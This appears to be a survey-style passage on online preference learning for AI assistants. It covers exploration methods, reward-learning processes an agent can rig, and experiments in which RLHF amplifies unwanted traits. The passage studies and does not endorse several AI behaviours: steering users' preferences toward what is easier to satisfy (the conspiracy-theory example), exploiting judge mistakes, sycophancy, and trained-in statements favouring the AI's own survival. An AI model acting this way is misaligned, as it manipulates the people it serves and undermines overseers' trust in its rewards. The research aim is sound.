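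No pricing method can do much better without further knowledge. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) prove in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* that the smallest achievable loss is of order √T if the seller starts with no knowledge of the demand curve. If the seller knows average demand at one price, this loss drops to order log T, because only the slope is unknown and every sale at any other price helps to estimate it.

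Some problems naturally produce variation in what the learner tries. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a study of an online retail agent, describes an earlier result for sellers with limited stock. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so a lightly modified version of the usual method learns without much deliberate experimentation. In the study's own advertising problem, learning stops when the agent bids zero, because it then gets no clicks, but one positive bid is enough to restart it. Varied user prompts might similarly help an assistant, but only if they lead to different kinds of answers.

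### Coverage in online preference learning

An assistant chooses among far more options than a seller does, and its initial policy may almost never write the best answer. Researchers call this a problem of *coverage*. Data cover a policy well if they contain the answers the policy would write, at reasonable rates. A common measure divides the policy's probability of writing each answer by that answer's probability in the data, and takes the largest ratio. If the data come from an initial policy that writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, and the ideal policy would write it half the time, this measure is at least 500,000.

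Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that repeated retraining does not necessarily solve the problem. They study online training with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The aim is a policy π that maximizes

average score − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where y is an answer, π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. For the ideal policy, β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals the answer's true score minus a constant for the prompt. DPO therefore treats this quantity as the score of the answer and fits it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model.

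Suppose there are only two possible answers and the initial policy almost always writes the worse one. Nearly every comparison then puts the worse answer against itself, so the label contains no information. Xie and colleagues prove that such an initial policy exists for every β below about 0.087. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in its first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds is then at least 1/8 below the best achievable value. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the number of rounds from about 260 to 134,000. The result also applies to DPO on a fixed dataset and to versions that collect comparisons in large batches.

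### Exploratory preference optimization

The method that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, and sample one answer from the current policy and one from the initial policy.
2. Ask the judge which answer is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to all earlier ones.
4. Choose the next policy π to minimize the objective below, summed over all the pairs.

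α·Σ log π(y₀) − Σ log σ(β·log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − β·log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)))

Here y₀ is the initial policy's answer, y₊ is the answer the judge preferred, y₋ is the one it rejected, and σ is the logistic function. The first sum is the exploration bonus, weighted by α ≥ 0. The second is the ordinary DPO penalty for fitting the labels badly.

Minimizing the first sum makes the initial policy's answers less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. In the two-answer example, comparing the worse answer with itself gives ordinary DPO no signal to change the policy. The bonus shifts probability to the other answer, so the next comparisons can test it. If judges dislike that answer, the DPO penalty moves the policy back.

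This is a form of *optimism*, the common reinforcement learning principle of treating an untested option as good until data show otherwise. The policy's implied score for an ordinary answer is that answer's true score minus the value the policy could achieve overall. Lowering the probability of ordinary answers therefore amounts to assuming that something better exists.

The comparison with the initial policy's answer also matters. Xie and colleagues report that the method can fail to explore if both answers come from the current policy, even when the initial policy has good coverage.

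Their guarantee uses a quantity called *coverability*. For this, imagine the single data distribution that best covers every policy the developer could train. Coverability, C, is the largest probability ratio that remains. With two answers, C is at most 2, because half of the data could come from each, even if the initial policy almost never writes one of them. The guarantee also makes these assumptions:

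- The set of candidate policies contains the ideal one.
- The quantity β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) stays within ±V for every candidate policy.
- Total scores lie between 0 and R, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If the developer sets α correctly, then after T comparisons the best policy found falls short of the ideal, with high probability, by at most a constant times

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·log(number of policies)/T),

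apart from further logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore roughly halves the bound, and the exponential dependence on 1/β is gone.

The bound can still be very large. With R = 5, the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000. This factor arises because judges almost always pick the same answer when two scores are far apart, so each label gives little information about the size of the gap. Coverability can also be very large for long texts. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective, which developers cannot guarantee for a neural network.

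### What exploration gained in experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO over three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, with the same procedure minus the bonus as the baseline. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, tested a different method, PbPO, on two 7-billion-parameter models. The first three rows of the table give XPO's results, and the last two give PbPO's. The PbPO rows report the better of two ordinary online methods and the better of two versions of PbPO.

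| Model | Test | Before preference training | Ordinary online training | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard (chat, win rate) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 48.4 | 50.8 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 63.6 | 67.6 | 72.4 |

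XPO's gains on the chat tests are about two points. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by three or four points between training runs with different random seeds, so chance could account for these gains. They also compared XPO with a model whose developers had varied the data in a simpler way, by generating eight answers to each prompt and comparing the best with the worst. That model used four times as many answers as XPO and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1).

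PbPO's gains are larger, and Jia averaged them over three random seeds. Each round of PbPO first trains an extra policy to write answers that differ from the current policy's in the ways that earlier comparisons covered least. The method finds these differences using the inverse of an information matrix, so it resembles experimental designs that choose the most informative input. The judge then compares an answer from each policy.

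The second part considers every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It picks the one that gives the new policy the smallest advantage over the previous policy, and trains the new policy to do well even under that reward model.

Training ran for 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, LLaMA2-7B reached 60.2% with PbPO and 51.7% with online DPO, while Qwen2-7B reached 87.2% and 76.5%. After only 100 rounds, PbPO's averages of 52.7 for LLaMA2-7B and 69.2 for Qwen2-7B exceeded those of the ordinary online methods after 300.

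But exploration in the usual sense probably accounts for less than half of PbPO's advantage. Jia removed each part in turn from the LLaMA2-7B version. Removing the extra policy lowered the final results, but removing the second part, which chooses the least favourable reward model, lowered them much more. This second part affects how the policy learns from the comparisons more than it affects which comparisons the judge sees. Jia calls it "reward-aware exploration", although it is a form of caution, the opposite of XPO's optimism.

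The benchmarks test whether answers to reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions are correct, so they do not show how well either method learned what people prefer.

### Judges with fixed preferences

The guarantees for XPO and PbPO assume that one fixed score function produces every label, and that a label depends only on the pair shown. The experiments could not test these assumptions on people, because Jia used labels from GPT-4 and Xie and colleagues used a trained preference model. When an automated judge stays unchanged throughout training and receives each pair separately, earlier interactions with the assistant cannot alter its preferences.

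People might react differently to a style when it is new than after long use. Suppose people prefer any new style to the standard answer 60% of the time while it is unfamiliar, but only 40% of the time once they are used to it. If a policy tried many styles a few times each, each style would win about 60% of its comparisons, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they all beat the standard. More exploration of this kind would not reveal the 40% rate.

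A change in the judge's preferences does not make up for a lack of variation in the answers, either. In a second simulation, Keskin and Zeevi let the true θ vary slowly between 2.5 and 4.5. In 20% of the runs, the estimate still settled at 1. They prove that a decision maker can avoid this problem and follow slow changes by fitting only a suitably chosen window of recent data. XPO fits all comparisons since the first round, so it would mix old preferences with new ones.

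Exploration can also find answers that exploit a judge's mistakes. If the judge prefers a confident but false explanation in 70% of its comparisons, the policy will learn to write it as soon as exploration produces it.

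## Proofs about people and goals that the AI can change

The guarantees for exploration assume that nothing the assistant does can change what the judge prefers. Without that assumption, a policy can score well either by doing what people want or by steering them towards wanting something easier to provide. Steering can raise the score even if the developer's estimate of people's preferences is always exact, so an unbiased estimate would not be enough to prevent steering.

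### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. In their running example, a child can ask either the mother or the father which career to pursue, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker's goal will earn the child a reward of 10, and the doctor's goal only 1.

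A *learning process* is a rule that assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent also has prior beliefs about the environment μ, which here is what each parent would say.

- The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the right goal and actions only help to reveal it. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h) for every history, summing over environments.
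- It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows.
- It is *riggable* if some policy would change that expectation.

The child's prior beliefs determine which of these applies:

| What the child believes beforehand | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
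| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The process in the middle row is influenceable because, if the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, no fixed fact about the family could account for both possible results. Asking the mother makes banker certainly right, and asking the father makes doctor certainly right.

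In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1, under either goal, for asking the mother. The child still scores highest by asking her (10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father), even though asking the father would be better according to both goals. They prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make an optimal policy accept one.

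An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. The two possible goals, a white win and a black win, each have a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the goals and lose.

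Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial equivalence between the two properties. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. When the parents' answers are separate coin tosses, for example, the counterpart assigns a goal of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to a family where both would say banker, and an equal mixture to a family where they disagree. If the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker goal. The counterpart has the same optimal behaviour as the original process, so the chess agent would still swap and lose. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects people only if the facts that determine the goal are the ones the designer intended.

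### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with the example of a goal written in an envelope. The agent cannot influence a goal that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour's time, the agent can write its own instead. The agent also cannot influence the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

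In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the right goal as the one the learning process would have produced under that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

One test of the remedy used a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money (a reward of 10 for a banker) or to a stethoscope (a reward of 1 for a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever she would say. The standard agent gave each goal equal weight until it first asked a parent, then adopted that parent's answer.

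| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Its reward by its own goal | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two separate coin tosses | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
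| Agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent could predict the answer but did better by never asking. The mother's answer is the right standard only because the designers made asking her the default. If they had chosen the father, the same agents would have scored differently. The remedy moves the choice of goal from the agent to whoever picks the default.

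Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance. They may even need to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. For an assistant, the counterfactual goal might be what a person would have preferred if they had never used it. Designers could estimate this by randomly withholding the assistant, but only as an average over many people.

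### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) include the person's changing preferences in their model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set of states of mind. Each state of mind θ (which no longer stands for a weight) has its own reward function R_θ. The probabilities of the next state and state of mind depend on the current ones and on the AI's action.

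In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given in his state of mind at the time. Over ten steps, his ratings total 100 if the AI leaves him alone. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he gives one rating of −100 and nine of 100, for a total of 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because clicks reflect what users want at the moment they click.

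A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, but over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues analyze a class of simple cases in which the person can undergo one irreversible change of mind. They prove that influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if the person's average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. But a short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait raises a user's rating today and erodes trust later, and a system that doesn't plan ahead ignores the later loss.

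The developer could instead count a different set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options:

| Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob, who starts in his natural state | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | Show conspiracy theories | Favours turning him into someone easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Ignores all his earlier objections |
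| Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in views he might have good reason to change |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Gives up improvements that only the AI could bring |
| Those he has at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Limits what the system can do, and can still favour clickbait |
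| One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to make that choice |
| All sets he could have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Leave him alone | Often rules out everything except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the second row, because people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have persuaded them. A policy can then get higher reward by flattering the judge, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF as an example of looking only one step ahead.

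Counting the preferences that Bob would have had without the AI closely resembles the counterfactual remedy. It works for Bob but not for Derek, another example. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. Without the AI, his preferences would favour poetry, so the best policy under this rule is to push him into it and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

In these examples, the developer knows every reward function and how the person's mind changes, so the drawbacks would remain even with perfect data. The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

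As with learning and dependence on praise, no one can tell from the numbers alone which changes to respect. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise when she is tired but welcomes it once she is energized. Her ratings, and the way they change, are identical to Bob's. Someone who wants the AI to encourage Diana but leave Bob alone needs information that is not in the model, such as what kind of influence caused the change.

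*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why a person's judgements changed. A developer might follow later judgements that reflect well-formed preferences, but disregard a change that happened because the person stopped carefully considering all the information. Constantly updating an assistant to a user's latest preferences does not avoid the choice of which changes to follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that such personalization still treats the currently inferred preferences as a fixed target.

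### Distorted experience that choices do not reveal

Bob's ratings were accurate reports of his state of mind, but people may also misread their own experience. Their choices are then misleading evidence of their preferences, even if those preferences never change. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which works with a fixed probability. The user has beliefs about these probabilities and revises those beliefs after every outcome. To choose, the user draws one plausible success rate for each option from those beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate, a method known as *Thompson sampling*. An AI learning about the user sees the choices but not the outcomes.

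Suppose that a distorted user sees a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that works with probability μ then appears to work with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that works 20% of the time appears to work 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 27% of the time. One of their simulations used this user and four options:

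| Option | Real success rate (μ) | Success rate the distorted user sees (ν) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 36% |

Now imagine an undistorted user for whom the real success rates are those in the last column. If both users start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of picking each option. Whichever they pick, they have the same probability of seeing a success, and they update their beliefs in the same way. Repeating this argument for each later choice shows that any given sequence of choices has the same probability for both users.

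The distortion is therefore not identifiable from choices alone. Any method that uses only the choices must be wrong at least half the time about one of the two users. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, Biechy and colleagues' classifiers were right about 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart.

How much this matters depends on u and v. The formula can be rewritten as ν = v + (u − v)μ, so the distorted user ranks the options correctly if u is larger than v. An AI that only needs to know which option is best can then trust the user's eventual favourite, although the gaps between options will look too small. But if u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, an option that works 60% of the time appears to work 50% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time appears to work 70% of the time. The user will come to favour the worst option, and an AI that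 trusts the user's choices will recommend it.

### Using failures to reveal confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is the psychological term for discounting evidence against what one already believes. ("Bias" does not have its statistical meaning in this phrase.) Biechy and colleagues assume that a user with confirmation bias notices every success, but notices a failure with a probability of at most

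C(1 − m)^p,

where m is the success rate the user expects, C is positive and p is greater than 1. The more confident the user is, the fewer failures the user notices.

Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever, under a mild condition on the user's initial beliefs about the other options. Unlike a greedy learner, this user keeps interpreting evidence against the chosen option as support for it. In a simulation with four options, after 1,000 choices, these users had lost 17 times as much in total as undistorted users by not choosing the best option.

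The same habit lets the AI detect confirmation bias. Suppose the AI can make an option fail, and the user starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen that option succeed five times and fail once, for an expected success rate of 5/6, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a rate of 5/22, or 23%, and will probably switch to another option, while a user who has read all 16 as successes expects 21/22, or 95%, and will probably stay.

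For any target error δ, Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of imposed failures is enough to identify the type of user from the next choice. Their proof requires the user to be very unlikely to notice any of the failures. If the initial beliefs are worth A successes and B failures, the condition is

C·B^p·Σ (A + B + j)^(−p) ≤ δ/6,

where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. With A = 5, B = 1, C = 0.01, p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the left side is about 0.002 and the limit is 0.017, so the condition holds. Their formula then gives 260 failures as sufficient. In simulations, about 16 were enough to tell the two types apart with 95% accuracy.

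In a gentler version, the user chooses freely and the AI makes the option fail only when the user picks it. This took about 27 rounds, but undistorted users experienced fewer than 10 imposed failures on average because they soon switched to another option.

These figures describe an extreme user. With C = 0.01 and an expected success rate of 83%, the user initially notices only one failure in 3,600. With C = 4, the user notices one in nine, which is still a strong distortion. At that setting, the forced test needed about 24 failures, and the gentler test did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds. When Biechy and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-4B play the user, it reported at most 35% of failures as successes, a far weaker distortion than in their main test.

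Imposed failures cannot reveal every distortion. For example, a user with a fixed distortion of u = 0.6 and v = 0 overlooks 40% of successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. To this user, an option that works half the time appears to work 30% of the time. An undistorted user whose option really works 30% of the time would react identically to every imposed failure, so no schedule of failures can distinguish the two users. Imposed successes could, because only the distorted user would overlook some of them.

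If v is above zero, the distorted user reads some imposed failures as successes, which distinguishes the two users. Biechy and colleagues do not prove how many failures a test would need. Their impossibility proof covers only fixed distortions, so they also leave open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias.

### People who are still learning what they like

A person can also choose badly for a while because they are inexperienced. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) find that what an observer can infer from watching such a person depends on how the person learns.

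Suppose first that we know only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the person's last choice is the best option. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But the observer cannot recover how much the person likes the other options. If someone always watches thrillers, the record would be the same whether comedies were just as good for them or worthless.

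More is possible if the person continues to choose every option occasionally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × estimated value), where β measures how consistently the learner picks the better option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with scores multiplied by β. If the learner's estimates approach the true values, the frequencies of the choices eventually reveal the differences between those values:

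value of A − value of B = (1/β)·log(frequency of A / frequency of B).

For example, suppose someone's long-run choices are 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. If β is 1, thrillers are ahead of comedies by 0.69 and of documentaries by 1.79. If β is 2, both gaps are half as large, so the observer must know β. Early mistakes distort the frequencies, but their share of the record shrinks. If the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, and no option becomes too rare, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for errors in the predicted choice probabilities.

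Their observer only watches, whereas an assistant can affect what the person learns. If an assistant recommends only thrillers, the person may never find out about documentaries, and then the assumption that the person's estimates approach the true values fails. The assumption also fails if confirmation bias keeps a user on an inferior option.

### Costs of experimenting on people

Biechy and colleagues warn that a test with even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, damage their trust or drive them away. They say that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. These limits can also make tests less informative. People who know that some failures are staged have good reason to ignore them, so someone without confirmation bias could react just like someone who has it.

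The test can also leave people with false beliefs. Suppose the option in the earlier example really works 80% of the time. After 16 imposed failures, the undistorted user expects it to work 23% of the time. The user would need about 100 more attempts, without imposed failures, to raise this expectation back to 70%, and would seldom choose the option in the meantime. Choices recorded after the test would therefore understate how useful the option is to that person.

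When a distortion is uncommon, many of the people an accurate test flags may not have it. If one user in ten has the distortion, and the test misclassifies 5% of users who have it and 5% of users who don't, about a third of the users it flags will not have it. An assistant that overrode those users' choices would be ignoring sound judgements. Correctly identifying a distortion also does not show how to correct it, or whether correcting it would leave the person better off.

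Milder methods, such as asking more questions, may still change what they measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes that eliciting a preference is an intervention. It reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. It also describes how stated preferences depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether people choose, rate or price the options.

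This is awkward for preference learning, because the most informative comparisons are often between answers that a judge finds almost equally good. A developer could randomly vary how many comparisons people make before a test question and check whether their responses to it differ. This would measure the effect of the earlier comparisons, but not of the test question itself, because nobody can respond to it without being asked.

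## Training experiments on language models

Most of the experiments below use automated judges with fixed preferences, so they can test bundling and repeated retraining, but not influence on people.

In the earlier robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, reward models that did well on held-out comparisons still led to poor policies. In the target-reaching task, the reward model gave an average score of 45.0 to the policy trained on it, which mostly spun its arm, and 3.4 to a policy that usually reached the target. When the researchers added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

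### A word that comes with better answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee studied the same problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's better answers tended to contain the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and its worse answers tended not to. The word stands in for any unwanted trait.

The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, following instructions that did not mention the word. Hahm and colleagues then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these pairs.

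They trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's scores, and separately with DPO. Before training, 19% of the answers to 500 test prompts contained the word, and both methods raised the share to 100%. The trained policy's answers also beat the original model's more and more often, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have concluded that the training had worked.

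A third method, *best-of-N*, leaves the policy unchanged. It draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the share of answers containing the word rose from 20% to 60%.

The comparisons show where the problem started. Hahm and colleagues also asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts each, and found the same pattern:

| Word in the preferred answer | Word in the rejected answer | GPT-4.1 labels | Human labels |
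|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| No | No | 55.55% | 58.41% |
| No | Yes | 0.12% | 1.31% |

Only about six of the 5,120 machine-labelled pairs had an answer without the word beating one with it. Keeping only the best and worst answers, which is a form of selection on the current label, makes the pattern more extreme. Suppose two of four answers contain the word, and each of these beats an answer without it three times in four. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, pairs in which only the best answer contains the word would be about 7.6 times as common as pairs in which only the worst does, instead of three times as common.

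To test whether the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the word itself, Hahm and colleagues compared pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which used the word. GPT-4.1 preferred the plain version in 79.4% of cases. The reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's own labels scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the scores implied by the DPO policy favored it in 74.4%. The estimated value of the word therefore has the wrong sign. The labels were accurate, but the word was bundled with quality, so the reward model's score for the word included part of the value of quality.

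### Testing what causes the increase

If the link between the word and quality causes the increase, a weaker link should make the increase smaller. Hahm and colleagues tested this with two more starting models. In one, answers with the word were only slightly better than answers without it, and in the second, they were about equally good.

| Link between word and quality | Pairs where only the preferred answer has the word | Pairs where only the rejected answer has it | Answers with the word, best of 1 | Answers with the word, best of 16 |
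|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% | 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | | No increase |

Even a small difference in quality was enough, because a label records which answer won but not by how much. In the models above, the link held mainly for one kind of prompt. When it held for all prompts, best-of-16 raised the share of answers with the word from 45.4% to 97.2%. Most of the rise came early. Two draws gave 65%, compared with the 70% they would have given if the reward model had always chosen an answer with the word when one was available.

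The share also rose under best-of-N for nine traits other than this word, including brand promotion, political propaganda and statements in favour of the AI's own survival.

Replacing the reward model did not prevent the increase. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had not been trained on this policy's answers. In matched pairs, these models scored the plain version higher 70% to 87% of the time, but the share of answers with the word still rose as N grew. Skywork-Reward, one of the four, gave matched answers an average of 3.2 with the word and 7.7 without it. On the policy's own answers, the averages were −6.3 with the word and −37.4 without it. The word itself lowered an answer's score by a few points, but the better content that came with it raised the score by far more.

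This part of the effect involves no bias. Even if the reward model scores both the word and quality correctly, selecting good answers will still favor the word when the policy rarely writes a good answer without it. The developer would need a policy that writes good answers without the word, since a more accurate reward model would not help.

To isolate the effect of the data, Hahm and colleagues trained two other language models, which had no such link, with reward models fitted to the original comparisons. At the point in training with the highest win rate, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The data alone can therefore transmit the trait, but much more weakly than the data and the original policy together. Chance might explain the increase in Llama-3.2-3B, which would be 20 extra answers, or a little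 under two standard errors, if this test used 500 prompts like the main one.

Hahm and colleagues also mixed ordinary preference data with pairs in which only the preferred answer had the word. When these pairs made up only 5% of the data, best-of-N amplified the word about as much as with the original comparisons.

### Remedies and their cost in quality

Retraining the reward model on new answers should help if those answers expose its mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that retraining often helps. They used a small policy and even smaller reward models, with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. In the first round, the judge's score fell sharply to below zero once training had moved the policy far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero even at that distance.

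The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time. A policy that continued from the previous round did not recover from early mistakes, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and the policy still exploited some of the reward model's errors after the fourth. Feedback shaped by the AI thus made the reward model more accurate in this experiment, as one would expect if each round added comparisons where the model had been wrong.

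Hahm and colleagues used the same approach for five rounds, adding comparisons on 2,560 new prompts each time. Use of the word grew as quickly in rounds two and three as in the first. It grew more slowly in round four and much less in round five, but by then the answers were also improving more slowly.

The make-up of the comparisons helps explain this result. By the end of the first round, nearly all of the policy's answers contained the word. The published shares imply that both answers contained it in about 95% of the 10,240 pairs added later, and that the answer with the word was preferred in almost all the rest. Pairs in which both answers contain the word can teach the reward model about quality, but little about the word itself. Retraining therefore diluted the misleading comparisons without adding the useful ones, which compare a good answer without the word to a good answer with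 it.

Hahm and colleagues also tested three methods for making reward models more robust:

- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- RRM adds artificial comparisons in which an answer to a different prompt loses, so that irrelevant features appear more evenly among winners and losers.
- InfoRM is trained to discard information in the answers that does not help to predict the labels.

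| Method | Matched pairs in which it favours the word | Highest share of answers with the word during PPO | Win rate reached against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited the word lost much of the improvement in quality. All three methods still favoured the word in matched pairs, and under best-of-N the word spread at almost the same rate with each. This is unsurprising for InfoRM, because the word helps to predict the labels in these data. When two features almost always occur together, changing the fitting method can only affect how the reward model divides the credit between them.

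Detection was only partly successful. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts on which the policy's answers fell into two separate groups with different scores. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. But 56% of the flagged prompts were false alarms, partly because a policy's answers can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to a trait.

### Whether the link arises without being built in

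Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link between the word and quality into their starting models, so their experiments show what happens once the link exists. They say it remains an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a trait that nobody had built in: agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They first derived when training makes a trait more common. Suppose that training finds the exact optimum for a reward r with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy. Each answer's probability is then multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. If a share p of the initial answers to a prompt has the trait, the share changes by

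p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among answers with the trait, m₀ is the average among the others, and Z is the average over all answers. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the initial policy always or never shows the trait, the change is zero.

A trait can become more common during training even if answers without it score higher on average. Suppose 20% of answers have the trait. One in ten of these scores 5 and the rest score 0, while every answer without the trait scores 1. The average score is then 0.5 with the trait and 1 without it. With a strong penalty (β = 5), the trait falls slightly, to 19.3% of answers. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it rises to 59%, because the few answers that score 5 become much more common.

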